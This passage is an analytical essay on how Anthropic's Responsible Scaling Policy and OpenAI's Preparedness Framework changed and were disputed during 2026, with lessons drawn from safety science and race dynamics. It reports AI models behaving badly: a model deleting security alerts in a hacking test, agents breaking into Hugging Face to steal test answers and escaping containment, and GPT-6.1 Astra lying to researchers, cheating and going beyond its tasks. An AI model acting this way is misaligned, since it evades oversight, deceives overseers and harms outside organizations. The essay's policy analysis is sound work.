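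The commitment to pause always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, traces how it changed between versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception became much broader in version 2.0, of October 2024, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then urge the US government to regulate.

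This exception was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took the commitment to be binding, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic also made smaller changes. In 2024, it admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. Version 2.2, of May 14, 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this and that weapon-makers were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal it. Anthropic put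 ASL-3 into effect the same month.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards, except under the footnote | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
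| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower being a model that can replace an entry-level researcher | One threshold, a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Argument that a model past the research threshold is safe | Required | Recommended to the industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards | In force | In force, whatever competitors do |
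| Overall assessment of risk | Not at regular intervals | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for later levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific public goals |
| Competitors' better safeguards | No commitment to match them | "Significant effort" to match them if the cost is similar |

Anthropic still promises to delay if it is about to have a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when Anthropic expects pausing to have the greatest downsides.

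Risk Reports cover the models Anthropic has released and the more dangerous ones it uses only internally. In each report, the company must estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors would impose much of the risk anyway, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and is supposed to keep the company to its mission. Anthropic also says it will publicly grade its progress toward the Roadmap's goals, which are not commitments.

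### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times over the next five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes.

Version 3.1, of April 2, clarified that the research threshold concerns how fast AI improves, not how productive researchers are. It also stated that Anthropic can still pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2, of April 29, let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of May 26, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under the old definition, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team, but now it has to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

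Version 3.4, of July 8, changed the research threshold again. A large speedup from AI tools does not count if other factors slow research down by as much. The new version also requires the company to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. The full report previously went to all staff with regular clearance, but now the company only has to give it to at least 200 employees. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2.

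Anthropic has already declared the research threshold met. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it did so on November 10 in a document for investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold.

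Version 3.4 gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they multiply a model's effective scale by 9. At twice the rate, a year brings two years' progress, so the multiple is 9 × 9 = 81. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, or a multiple of about 76 in this example. Probably no one can measure AI progress well enough to tell 76 from 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

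### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic thinks the old policy succeeded in some ways. It pushed the company to develop filters that block help with weapons, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, as with the biological tests, and evidence that left its own staff uncertain was unlikely to persuade anyone else. Governments also moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness.

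A single company may be unable to implement the highest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that says security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Outsiders would probably have found that change harder to notice than the one Anthropic made.

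Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Williams and Freund, the company also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

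The November declaration gives this last argument some support. Anthropic relied on forecasts to declare that a threshold had been met, although it could have waited for clearer evidence. It would have had much more reason to wait if the declaration had required security against theft by states. But a declaration that changes less is less valuable, and Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

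### What critics object to

A safety rule matters most when it is hard to follow, so a company that drops the rule at that point was never really constrained by it. Anthropic's own experience supports this objection. The company credits its old policy with making it develop ASL-3 safeguards, and the policy had that effect because it required them before new models could launch. A Roadmap goal puts less pressure on staff, since missing it does not stop a launch.

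People outside the company may also have relied on the commitment. A legislator who believed Anthropic would stop before things became dangerous had less reason to propose a law requiring it to. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had made its promise sound firmer than it was, and think some people may now trust its new commitments less. They also worry that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will drop their own commitments to pause without adding anything like Risk Reports.

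Version 3.1 confirms that Anthropic is free to pause, but this does not fully answer the critics, because nobody can count on a voluntary pause in advance and the company can end one whenever it likes. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

### GovAI's three options

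Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mostly because of the pause, but became more positive after studying it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really stop, so to them the lost commitment was not worth much. They compare three things Anthropic could have done:

- It could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, which in its view would have cost it its place among the leading developers.
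- It could have kept the commitment and used the exception to go ahead anyway. This would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot.
- It could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures, which is what it did.

They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not keep. They also value the attention to internal models, and note that no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they say Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should press harder for it. Anthropic has since planned some work on this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework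 by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company announced in its October Roadmap that it would produce a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed.

The comparison leaves out a fourth option, which was to keep the pause as the normal rule but make the exception harder to use. Anthropic could, for example, have required an outside body to agree that a competitor's model had changed the situation. That would have weakened the temptation in the second option, because the company would no longer have decided whether its own excuse was valid.

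### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI has a similar exception, but without the outside body. Under its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

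OpenAI's exception is narrower than the one in Anthropic's version 2.0, which applied even if a competitor was only about to pass a threshold. OpenAI has to wait for a competitor's release. Its requirements also stay in force until it makes a case for relaxing them, whereas under Anthropic's version 3.0 the stronger safeguards remain recommendations until competitors adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead.

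OpenAI's arrangement places the burden of proof better, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that burden. The clause therefore creates the incentive that Williams and Freund warn about. If a competitor releases a dangerous model the week before OpenAI plans a launch, OpenAI will want to conclude that its own launch adds little risk. That conclusion might be right, since a criminal who can already use one unprotected model gains little from a second. But if two companies both reason this way, each can use the other's model to justify releasing its own.

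### Is a rule unworkable because it stops the work?

In safety science, changing a rule is often the right response to people breaking it, especially when the violations are situational. If Anthropic had kept a security requirement that no company could meet, its staff might have learned to get around it by interpreting it loosely, and then done the same with other rules. When the company announced version 2.0 of the policy in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promised to learn from how other high-consequence industries manage risk.

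But Anthropic's commitment to pause was meant to stop the work, whereas nobody wanted British Rail's shunters to stop coupling wagons. Such a rule is still workable, just as a driver can obey a red signal even though it makes the train late. Anthropic could always have complied by pausing, though this would have been expensive and perhaps ruinous.

A stronger defense is that the rule was bad in Reason's sense, or wrong for the circumstances. If one company's pause would make the world more dangerous, pausing would be mistaken compliance, like waiting for instructions in the accommodation block on Piper Alpha. Whether a pause would have that effect depends on how far behind the other developers are and whether any would follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it changed the rule because of a prediction that nobody could yet check.

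### Four tests for a changed rule

An organization that benefits from a looser rule can drift as NASA did, with each revision making the next seem normal. The cases so far suggest four rules of thumb for telling this drift from a sound revision. We can try them on NASA's 1983 decision to waive its requirement for a backup seal in the shuttle's booster joints, a change that turned out badly.

| Test | Sign of a sound change | NASA's waiver |
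|---|---|---|
| Timing | It comes before the organization needs it | It came about three months after managers accepted that the backup might not work |
| Reasons | They are public and specific enough to check | They were in internal documents |
| Approval | Someone who gains nothing from the looser rule agrees | NASA approved it |
| Replacement | Another protection covers the same danger | The shuttle kept flying with the same joint |

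Version 3.0 does better than the waiver, but not on every test.

The timing of the change is hard to judge. Anthropic says it deliberately restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, which is better than waiting until it was about to break a commitment. But it was already close to one threshold. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the lower research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment, and version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. In Anthropic's favor, it had just published such an explanation for Claude Opus 4.6 without being required to.

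The timing test is limited because people often discover that a definition is unclear only when they have to apply it, so honest corrections will cluster around close calls, just as self-serving ones do. It helps to check the direction of the changes too, much as Barkett and colleagues proposed, because honest corrections should sometimes make things harder for the company. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has revised the research threshold twice and the threshold for new weapons once. In the first revision it chose the reading that was harder to satisfy, and the other two also seem to have made a threshold harder to reach. However, the current wording lets Anthropic declare the research threshold met based on what it expects to happen, which makes an early warning possible. Most of the changes that made the policy stricter concerned oversight and disclosure. Three revisions are too few to prove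 drift, but it is worth checking whether later ones follow the same pattern.

Anthropic does best on publishing its reasons. On the day of the change it explained which parts of the old policy had failed, and its claim about incentives was specific enough to compare with what the company did in November. But Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks, and references to hacking, from version 3.0 without explaining why. Although hacking had only been under assessment and was never a full category, the omission looks worse after a year in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems.

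Version 3.0 does worst on the approval test. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust anyway. On his reading, Anthropic also claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If so, the people who decide what the research threshold requires would gain a great deal from a lenient answer.

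Anthropic replaced a rule that could stop a model with rules that make the company explain itself. In Reason's picture of layered defenses, a Risk Report doesn't block anything, though it may lead someone else to act. The reports have already exposed a disagreement, since METR published its doubts about the research threshold. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers, so readers can't tell who is right.

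Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company met one of the Roadmap's goals almost three months early. It built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters, and judged that the system did at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. This addresses part of the danger that stronger safeguards would have, but it does nothing to stop a government from stealing a model.

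### Delaying the looser rule

A company could pass more of these tests by promising to wait a year before loosening its policy, unless an independent body agrees to the change sooner. It could still tighten the policy immediately. A company that found a real flaw in a rule would have to persuade that body or wait, and it could no longer remove a requirement on its own shortly before the requirement applied.

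Such a promise would have made a difference in 2026. Version 2.2's requirements would have stayed in force until February 2027, so they would still have applied in November, when Anthropic declared the research threshold met. If its models had also met the old definition, Anthropic would have had to secure them against theft by states, pause, or publicly invoke the exception for careless competitors. Invoking it would have meant naming the competitor and the safeguards that company lacked.

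## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in 2026: a disputed breach and a release called off

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, before a breach could occur. Earlier that month, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics said the release broke a rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company writes, interprets and applies itself. OpenAI replied that the critics had misunderstood the rule. In August it found that a new model might have reached the framework's highest level of danger, and in September it called off the release of another model that had behaved badly in tests.

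### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI research that speeds up AI itself. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. These are the ones for cybersecurity:

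| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice | Build zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
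| Inside the company | Strong security, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Safeguards during development, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what they must be |

A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about.

When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it had not yet specified any safeguards for the Critical level. It wrote that it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high".

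### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model to reach the cutoffs on all three of the company's hacking tests. In one test, set in a simulated computer network, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. In one scenario, it set off alarms, found a key to the alarm system, deleted the alerts and finished the task.

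OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it has no definitive evidence that the model is High for cybersecurity, but treats it as High because it cannot rule this out. Sam Altman was less careful, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

The framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High capability. The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards are needed only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI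 believed the model lacked this ability.

OpenAI had already made this argument in a note in the system card. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that every High model needs the safeguards. It promised to make its intended meaning clearer in future versions.

### Which reading fits the text

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's entry on High cybersecurity capability, in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI can answer that the two columns should be read together, so it doesn't need a safeguard against a risk that is absent. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy also gives OpenAI some support, because it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to autonomy in a High or Critical model.

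An appendix, however, suggests that every High model needs a report, in which OpenAI can try to prove that the model lacks autonomy. The appendix lists the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough, and the first is that the model cannot act autonomously. That argument would be pointless if OpenAI needed these safeguards only for autonomous models.

OpenAI would have struggled to prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for such a report, because the monitors reviewed the model's actions only afterwards. The US government's AI testing center observed GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This makes it harder to assume that the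 model lacks autonomy, though it doesn't show that the model could run an attack alone.

OpenAI treated the model as High in hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy even though it couldn't rule autonomy out either. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

The Midas Project therefore has the better case, though not an overwhelming one. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. Gallagher's article draws on the Midas Project's own work, so it is not independent.

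### How SB 53 makes a company's own policy binding

The dispute had legal as well as reputational stakes for OpenAI because California's SB 53 had taken effect in January 2026. The law requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether they comply. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), they generally have 15 days to report an incident that causes harm, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

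A company can choose most of what its framework requires and change it later, but breaking a requirement while it is in force can be illegal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI could have amended the sentence before the launch.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In February, the California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release.

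### A fine worth ten minutes of revenue

According to Gallagher, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. The maximum penalty would be 0.002% of that, compared with 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

Suppose OpenAI had delayed a launch by a week to build the missing safeguards and lost 1% of that week's revenue. At November's rate, the delay would have cost about $9.6 million. If it had expected an even chance of the maximum fine for launching on time, the expected penalty would have been $500,000, so a company that cared only about money would have launched. Several violations could bring several fines, but it would take about 19 violations, each with the same even chance of a fine, for the expected penalties to match the cost of the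 delay.

The law may still have some effect, since even small penalties seem to have made American workplaces safer. A public finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety policy could worry customers and regulators far more than the fine would. But that finding is difficult to make if the company can say the policy meant something else.

Raising the fine would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because a company facing large penalties for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vaguer ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards. If so, Anthropic could drop its pause commitment in February without violating the framework it had written for California.

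Larger fines would work better if the state or an independent body wrote some of the requirements. Gallagher's model is American accounting, where a private board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator supervises the board. She also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of advanced models "under training or evaluation" and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if they eventually applied to more companies, but that they might be needed anyway.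 The proposal would leave OpenAI less room for interpretation, since an investigator can check whether a monitor was running.

### Had the models already reached Critical in July?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July raised a more serious question: whether the models that carried it out were Critical under the framework. If they were, OpenAI had to halt their development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

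Several experts thought the criteria for Critical were met. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes Calvin, who thought the unreleased model in the attack looked "awfully like" it met them. Johnston pointed out that the agents had operated independently over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and combined several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

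Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system. One company's systems may also not count as "many" critical systems.

The second definition of Critical fits the incident better, because it doesn't mention severity or require many targets. It covers a model that can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended, or "hardened", targets when given a general goal. OpenAI had given its agents a hacking test, and they worked out for themselves that they could steal the answers from another company. OpenAI could still argue that the attack was not novel enough or that the target was not hardened, since the framework defines neither word. It could not argue that the result doesn't count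 because it had removed the models' usual safeguards, since the framework calls for measuring what a model can do when it almost never refuses.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. On August 7 it said that previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been assessed as High. It did not name the more capable, unreleased model that had taken part in the attack alongside Sol.

The July incident also weakened OpenAI's defense from February. Johnston argued that models able to work alone for days clearly have long-range autonomy. If they do, the rule requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment even on OpenAI's own reading. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, and the rule addresses the risk that a model gets past the company's own containment and monitoring, which is a reason to apply it even if OpenAI replies that a test is not a deployment.

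### The August pause

OpenAI's August 7 statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), was about a different model, Astra, which had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The company had tested Astra over the previous few days and concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

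OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. The new monitoring also added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

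OpenAI gave up a lot with these steps, but it continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls. Whether the framework allowed this depends on two points. First, the framework requires a halt for models that reach Critical, and OpenAI had said only that it could not rule Critical out. In February, though, the company had treated the same uncertainty about High as a reason to apply High safeguards. Second, the framework lifts the halt once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company might argue that its list of stricter controls was that standard, but the list names kinds of protection without defining how well they must work.

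OpenAI could have avoided much of this difficulty by writing the standard earlier. It had left that part of the framework blank for almost 16 months, a latent condition much like Anthropic's undefined upper safety levels. It then had to decide what safe development required while researchers waited to resume their work.

OpenAI was also late in revising the framework. It had written that it "expected" to do so before reaching Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on August 18. Because OpenAI had stated only an expectation, the delay was probably not a violation.

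On September 3, 27 days after the first statement, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encrypted copies of the model among the new protections. OpenAI had planned to offer the most advanced hacking abilities only to a group of testers at first. A halt of a few weeks may still have achieved its purpose if the safeguards are good, but it was a much smaller obstacle than the phrase "halt further development" suggests.

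### When the author interprets the rule

A violation is hard to establish when the company that may have committed it also decides what the rule required. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews models under the framework. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may act without the group. The board of directors can reverse a decision, but nobody outside the company has a formal role in interpreting the framework.

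If a rule's author can explain after the fact what it was supposed to mean, almost any violation can become a misunderstanding. But it would also be unfair to hold a company to every unintended implication of its wording, because people do write ambiguous sentences. Investigators at Chernobyl first blamed the operators for breaking rules that turned out not to exist.

Internal records could help show whether OpenAI's reading of its rule was honest or an excuse. If drafts or meeting notes from April 2025 show that OpenAI always meant the safeguards to depend on autonomy, it followed its rule but had worded it badly. If the staff had planned to apply the safeguards to every High model and someone found another reading shortly before the launch, the release was probably a violation for the employer's benefit. It would also matter whether anyone had warned that the safeguards were missing. The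 note in the system card shows that OpenAI saw the problem by the day of the release, but not how it reacted.

Outsiders can check whether a company keeps to its interpretation of its own framework when that becomes burdensome. OpenAI's interpretation reduced its duties in February, but by July the same interpretation should have increased them, because the models had become more autonomous. OpenAI added much stronger monitoring in August, but only after the break-in.

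Another approach comes from contract law, where courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it. If California did the same with safety frameworks, OpenAI would have had to provide the safeguards in February or amend the rule first. Companies would then have a reason to look for ambiguities before a launch, though they might also write fewer rules.

Precise numbers help less than one might hope, because a company can still dispute which models a rule covers even when nobody can dispute the number. Gallagher describes an xAI policy not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week after publishing the policy, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

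### GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. It was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which makes these faults more dangerous because a person is less likely to be checking each step.

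Under the framework, OpenAI can justify releasing a powerful model partly by arguing that it reliably follows instructions and shows very little deception. Such results would have undermined both arguments for GPT-6.1 Astra. But the public reports do not establish whether the framework required OpenAI to call off the release or the company's leaders used their own judgment.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, academics mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Ford's managers did sell a car that had failed crash tests, so OpenAI could have decided otherwise. Baronchelli also noted that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause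 harm.

OpenAI was under pressure both to release models quickly and to be more cautious. It released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. But it was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, and it disclosed another escape at about the same time. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the decision to delay the model came amid a wider industry push to slow the development of more autonomous systems.

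### Better detection or changed incentives?

Detection clearly worked to some extent, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem before the public had the model. But a company can find a problem and release a model anyway, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra was stronger, since lying to researchers is much harder to dismiss than testers' feeling that something is slightly off.

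The July incident at Hugging Face probably changed OpenAI's incentives as well. Another break-in would have damaged the company far more after that incident than before it, because state officials had already accused OpenAI of being unable or unwilling to ensure safety. OpenAI has said its new safety measures are not simply a reaction to the breach, but in its August post it gave both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for strengthening them. The incident also led the company to monitor more of its models' work, which improved detection.

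The two effects can multiply each other. Suppose that delaying a model costs $100 million, and that the company launches if it expects to lose less than this from a serious incident:

| Situation | Chance of an incident | Cost of an incident | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests, before July | 1% | $2 billion | $20 million | Launch |
| Bad tests, before July | 4% | $2 billion | $80 million | Launch |
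| Good tests, after July | 1% | $4 billion | $40 million | Launch |
| Bad tests, after July | 4% | $4 billion | $160 million | Hold |

With these invented figures, neither the bad test results nor the memory of July would have stopped the launch alone. But that result depends on the assumed cost of waiting. OpenAI had just released three new models, so it may have lost little by holding back a fourth. If the delay cost only $50 million, the bad tests would have stopped the launch even before July.

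So both most likely played a part, and it was also a convenient time to wait. One decision is not enough to tell how much each contributed. It would help to know whether OpenAI had set a passing score before it tested the model. If it had, and the model failed, the company may have been following a rule that would also work in a less cautious year. If its leaders decided only after seeing the results, the next decision could depend more on how recently something had gone wrong. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, one of the academics who welcomed the move, wants independent oversight partly because outsiders cannot see how such decisions are made.

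OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Barez warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. If GPT-6.2 Astra passed the tests its predecessor failed, this would be weaker evidence that the problem was fixed than good behavior on new tests that were not used in the fix.

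## The race between developers: too much risk with no single rule-breaker

OpenAI could call off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could not stop its competitors from releasing something just as dangerous. Together, several developers can create more risk than any of them wants, even if each acts reasonably and none breaks a rule. Safety researchers described failures of this kind in shipping and the chemical industry in the 1990s.

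### How work drifts toward the edge

Jens Rasmussen, the Danish engineer whose three levels of performance Reason built on, later came to think that errors and violations explain too little about accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Past one, the organization goes bankrupt. Past another, people have more work than they can bear, and past the last, the work is unsafe. Managers demand efficiency to stay away from bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to keep their workload bearable. Both pressures move work toward the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push back, but only while they last.

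Backup protections hide this drift, because when a system has several defenses, weakening one has no visible effect. How much one department can safely cut therefore depends on what the others have already cut, which it usually can't see.

Rasmussen applies this to the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies were carrying excess loads, and the ferry company was letting too many passengers on board, all of which made the ship less stable. Managers had also moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and were putting the crew under time pressure. Different people made these decisions at different times, mostly to save money, and none of them could easily see how the decisions combined. In Rasmussen's view, preventing the final slip in such a system only postpones the accident,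 because some other ordinary variation will trigger it later.

Competition can also weaken the outsiders who are supposed to stop the drift. According to Rasmussen, when the shipping market was depressed in the 1980s, competition neutralized the insurers and national authorities that oversaw ship owners.

Rasmussen does not measure the pressures or the distance to the boundary, and he relies on court reports of accidents, so he can't say how many companies drifted and then stopped in time. He also assumes people don't know where the boundary is, so his main remedy is to make it visible and let them practice working near it. But companies in a race may see the boundary clearly and cross it anyway.

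### Five developers and one shared disaster

Suppose five developers can each gain 3 by cutting their safety testing and launching sooner. Each cut adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which all five would lose 100 each. A developer that cuts its testing therefore expects to lose 1 from the risk it adds.

| Situation | Gain | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer cuts: its own result | 3 | 1 | +2 |
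| One developer cuts: each of the other four | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All five cut | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| All five cut, and the gain was only a lead over rivals | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Each developer does better by cutting, whatever the others do. If the other four have already cut, a developer that holds back expects to lose 4, while one that also cuts expects to lose 2. So all five cut, although each would be better off if none did. The last row may be closer to AI, since much of the value of launching early comes from launching before somebody else.

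People outside the companies do worse. If they would lose 10,000 in the disaster, the five cuts together give them an expected loss of 500, which none of the companies includes in its calculations.

### A formal model of the race

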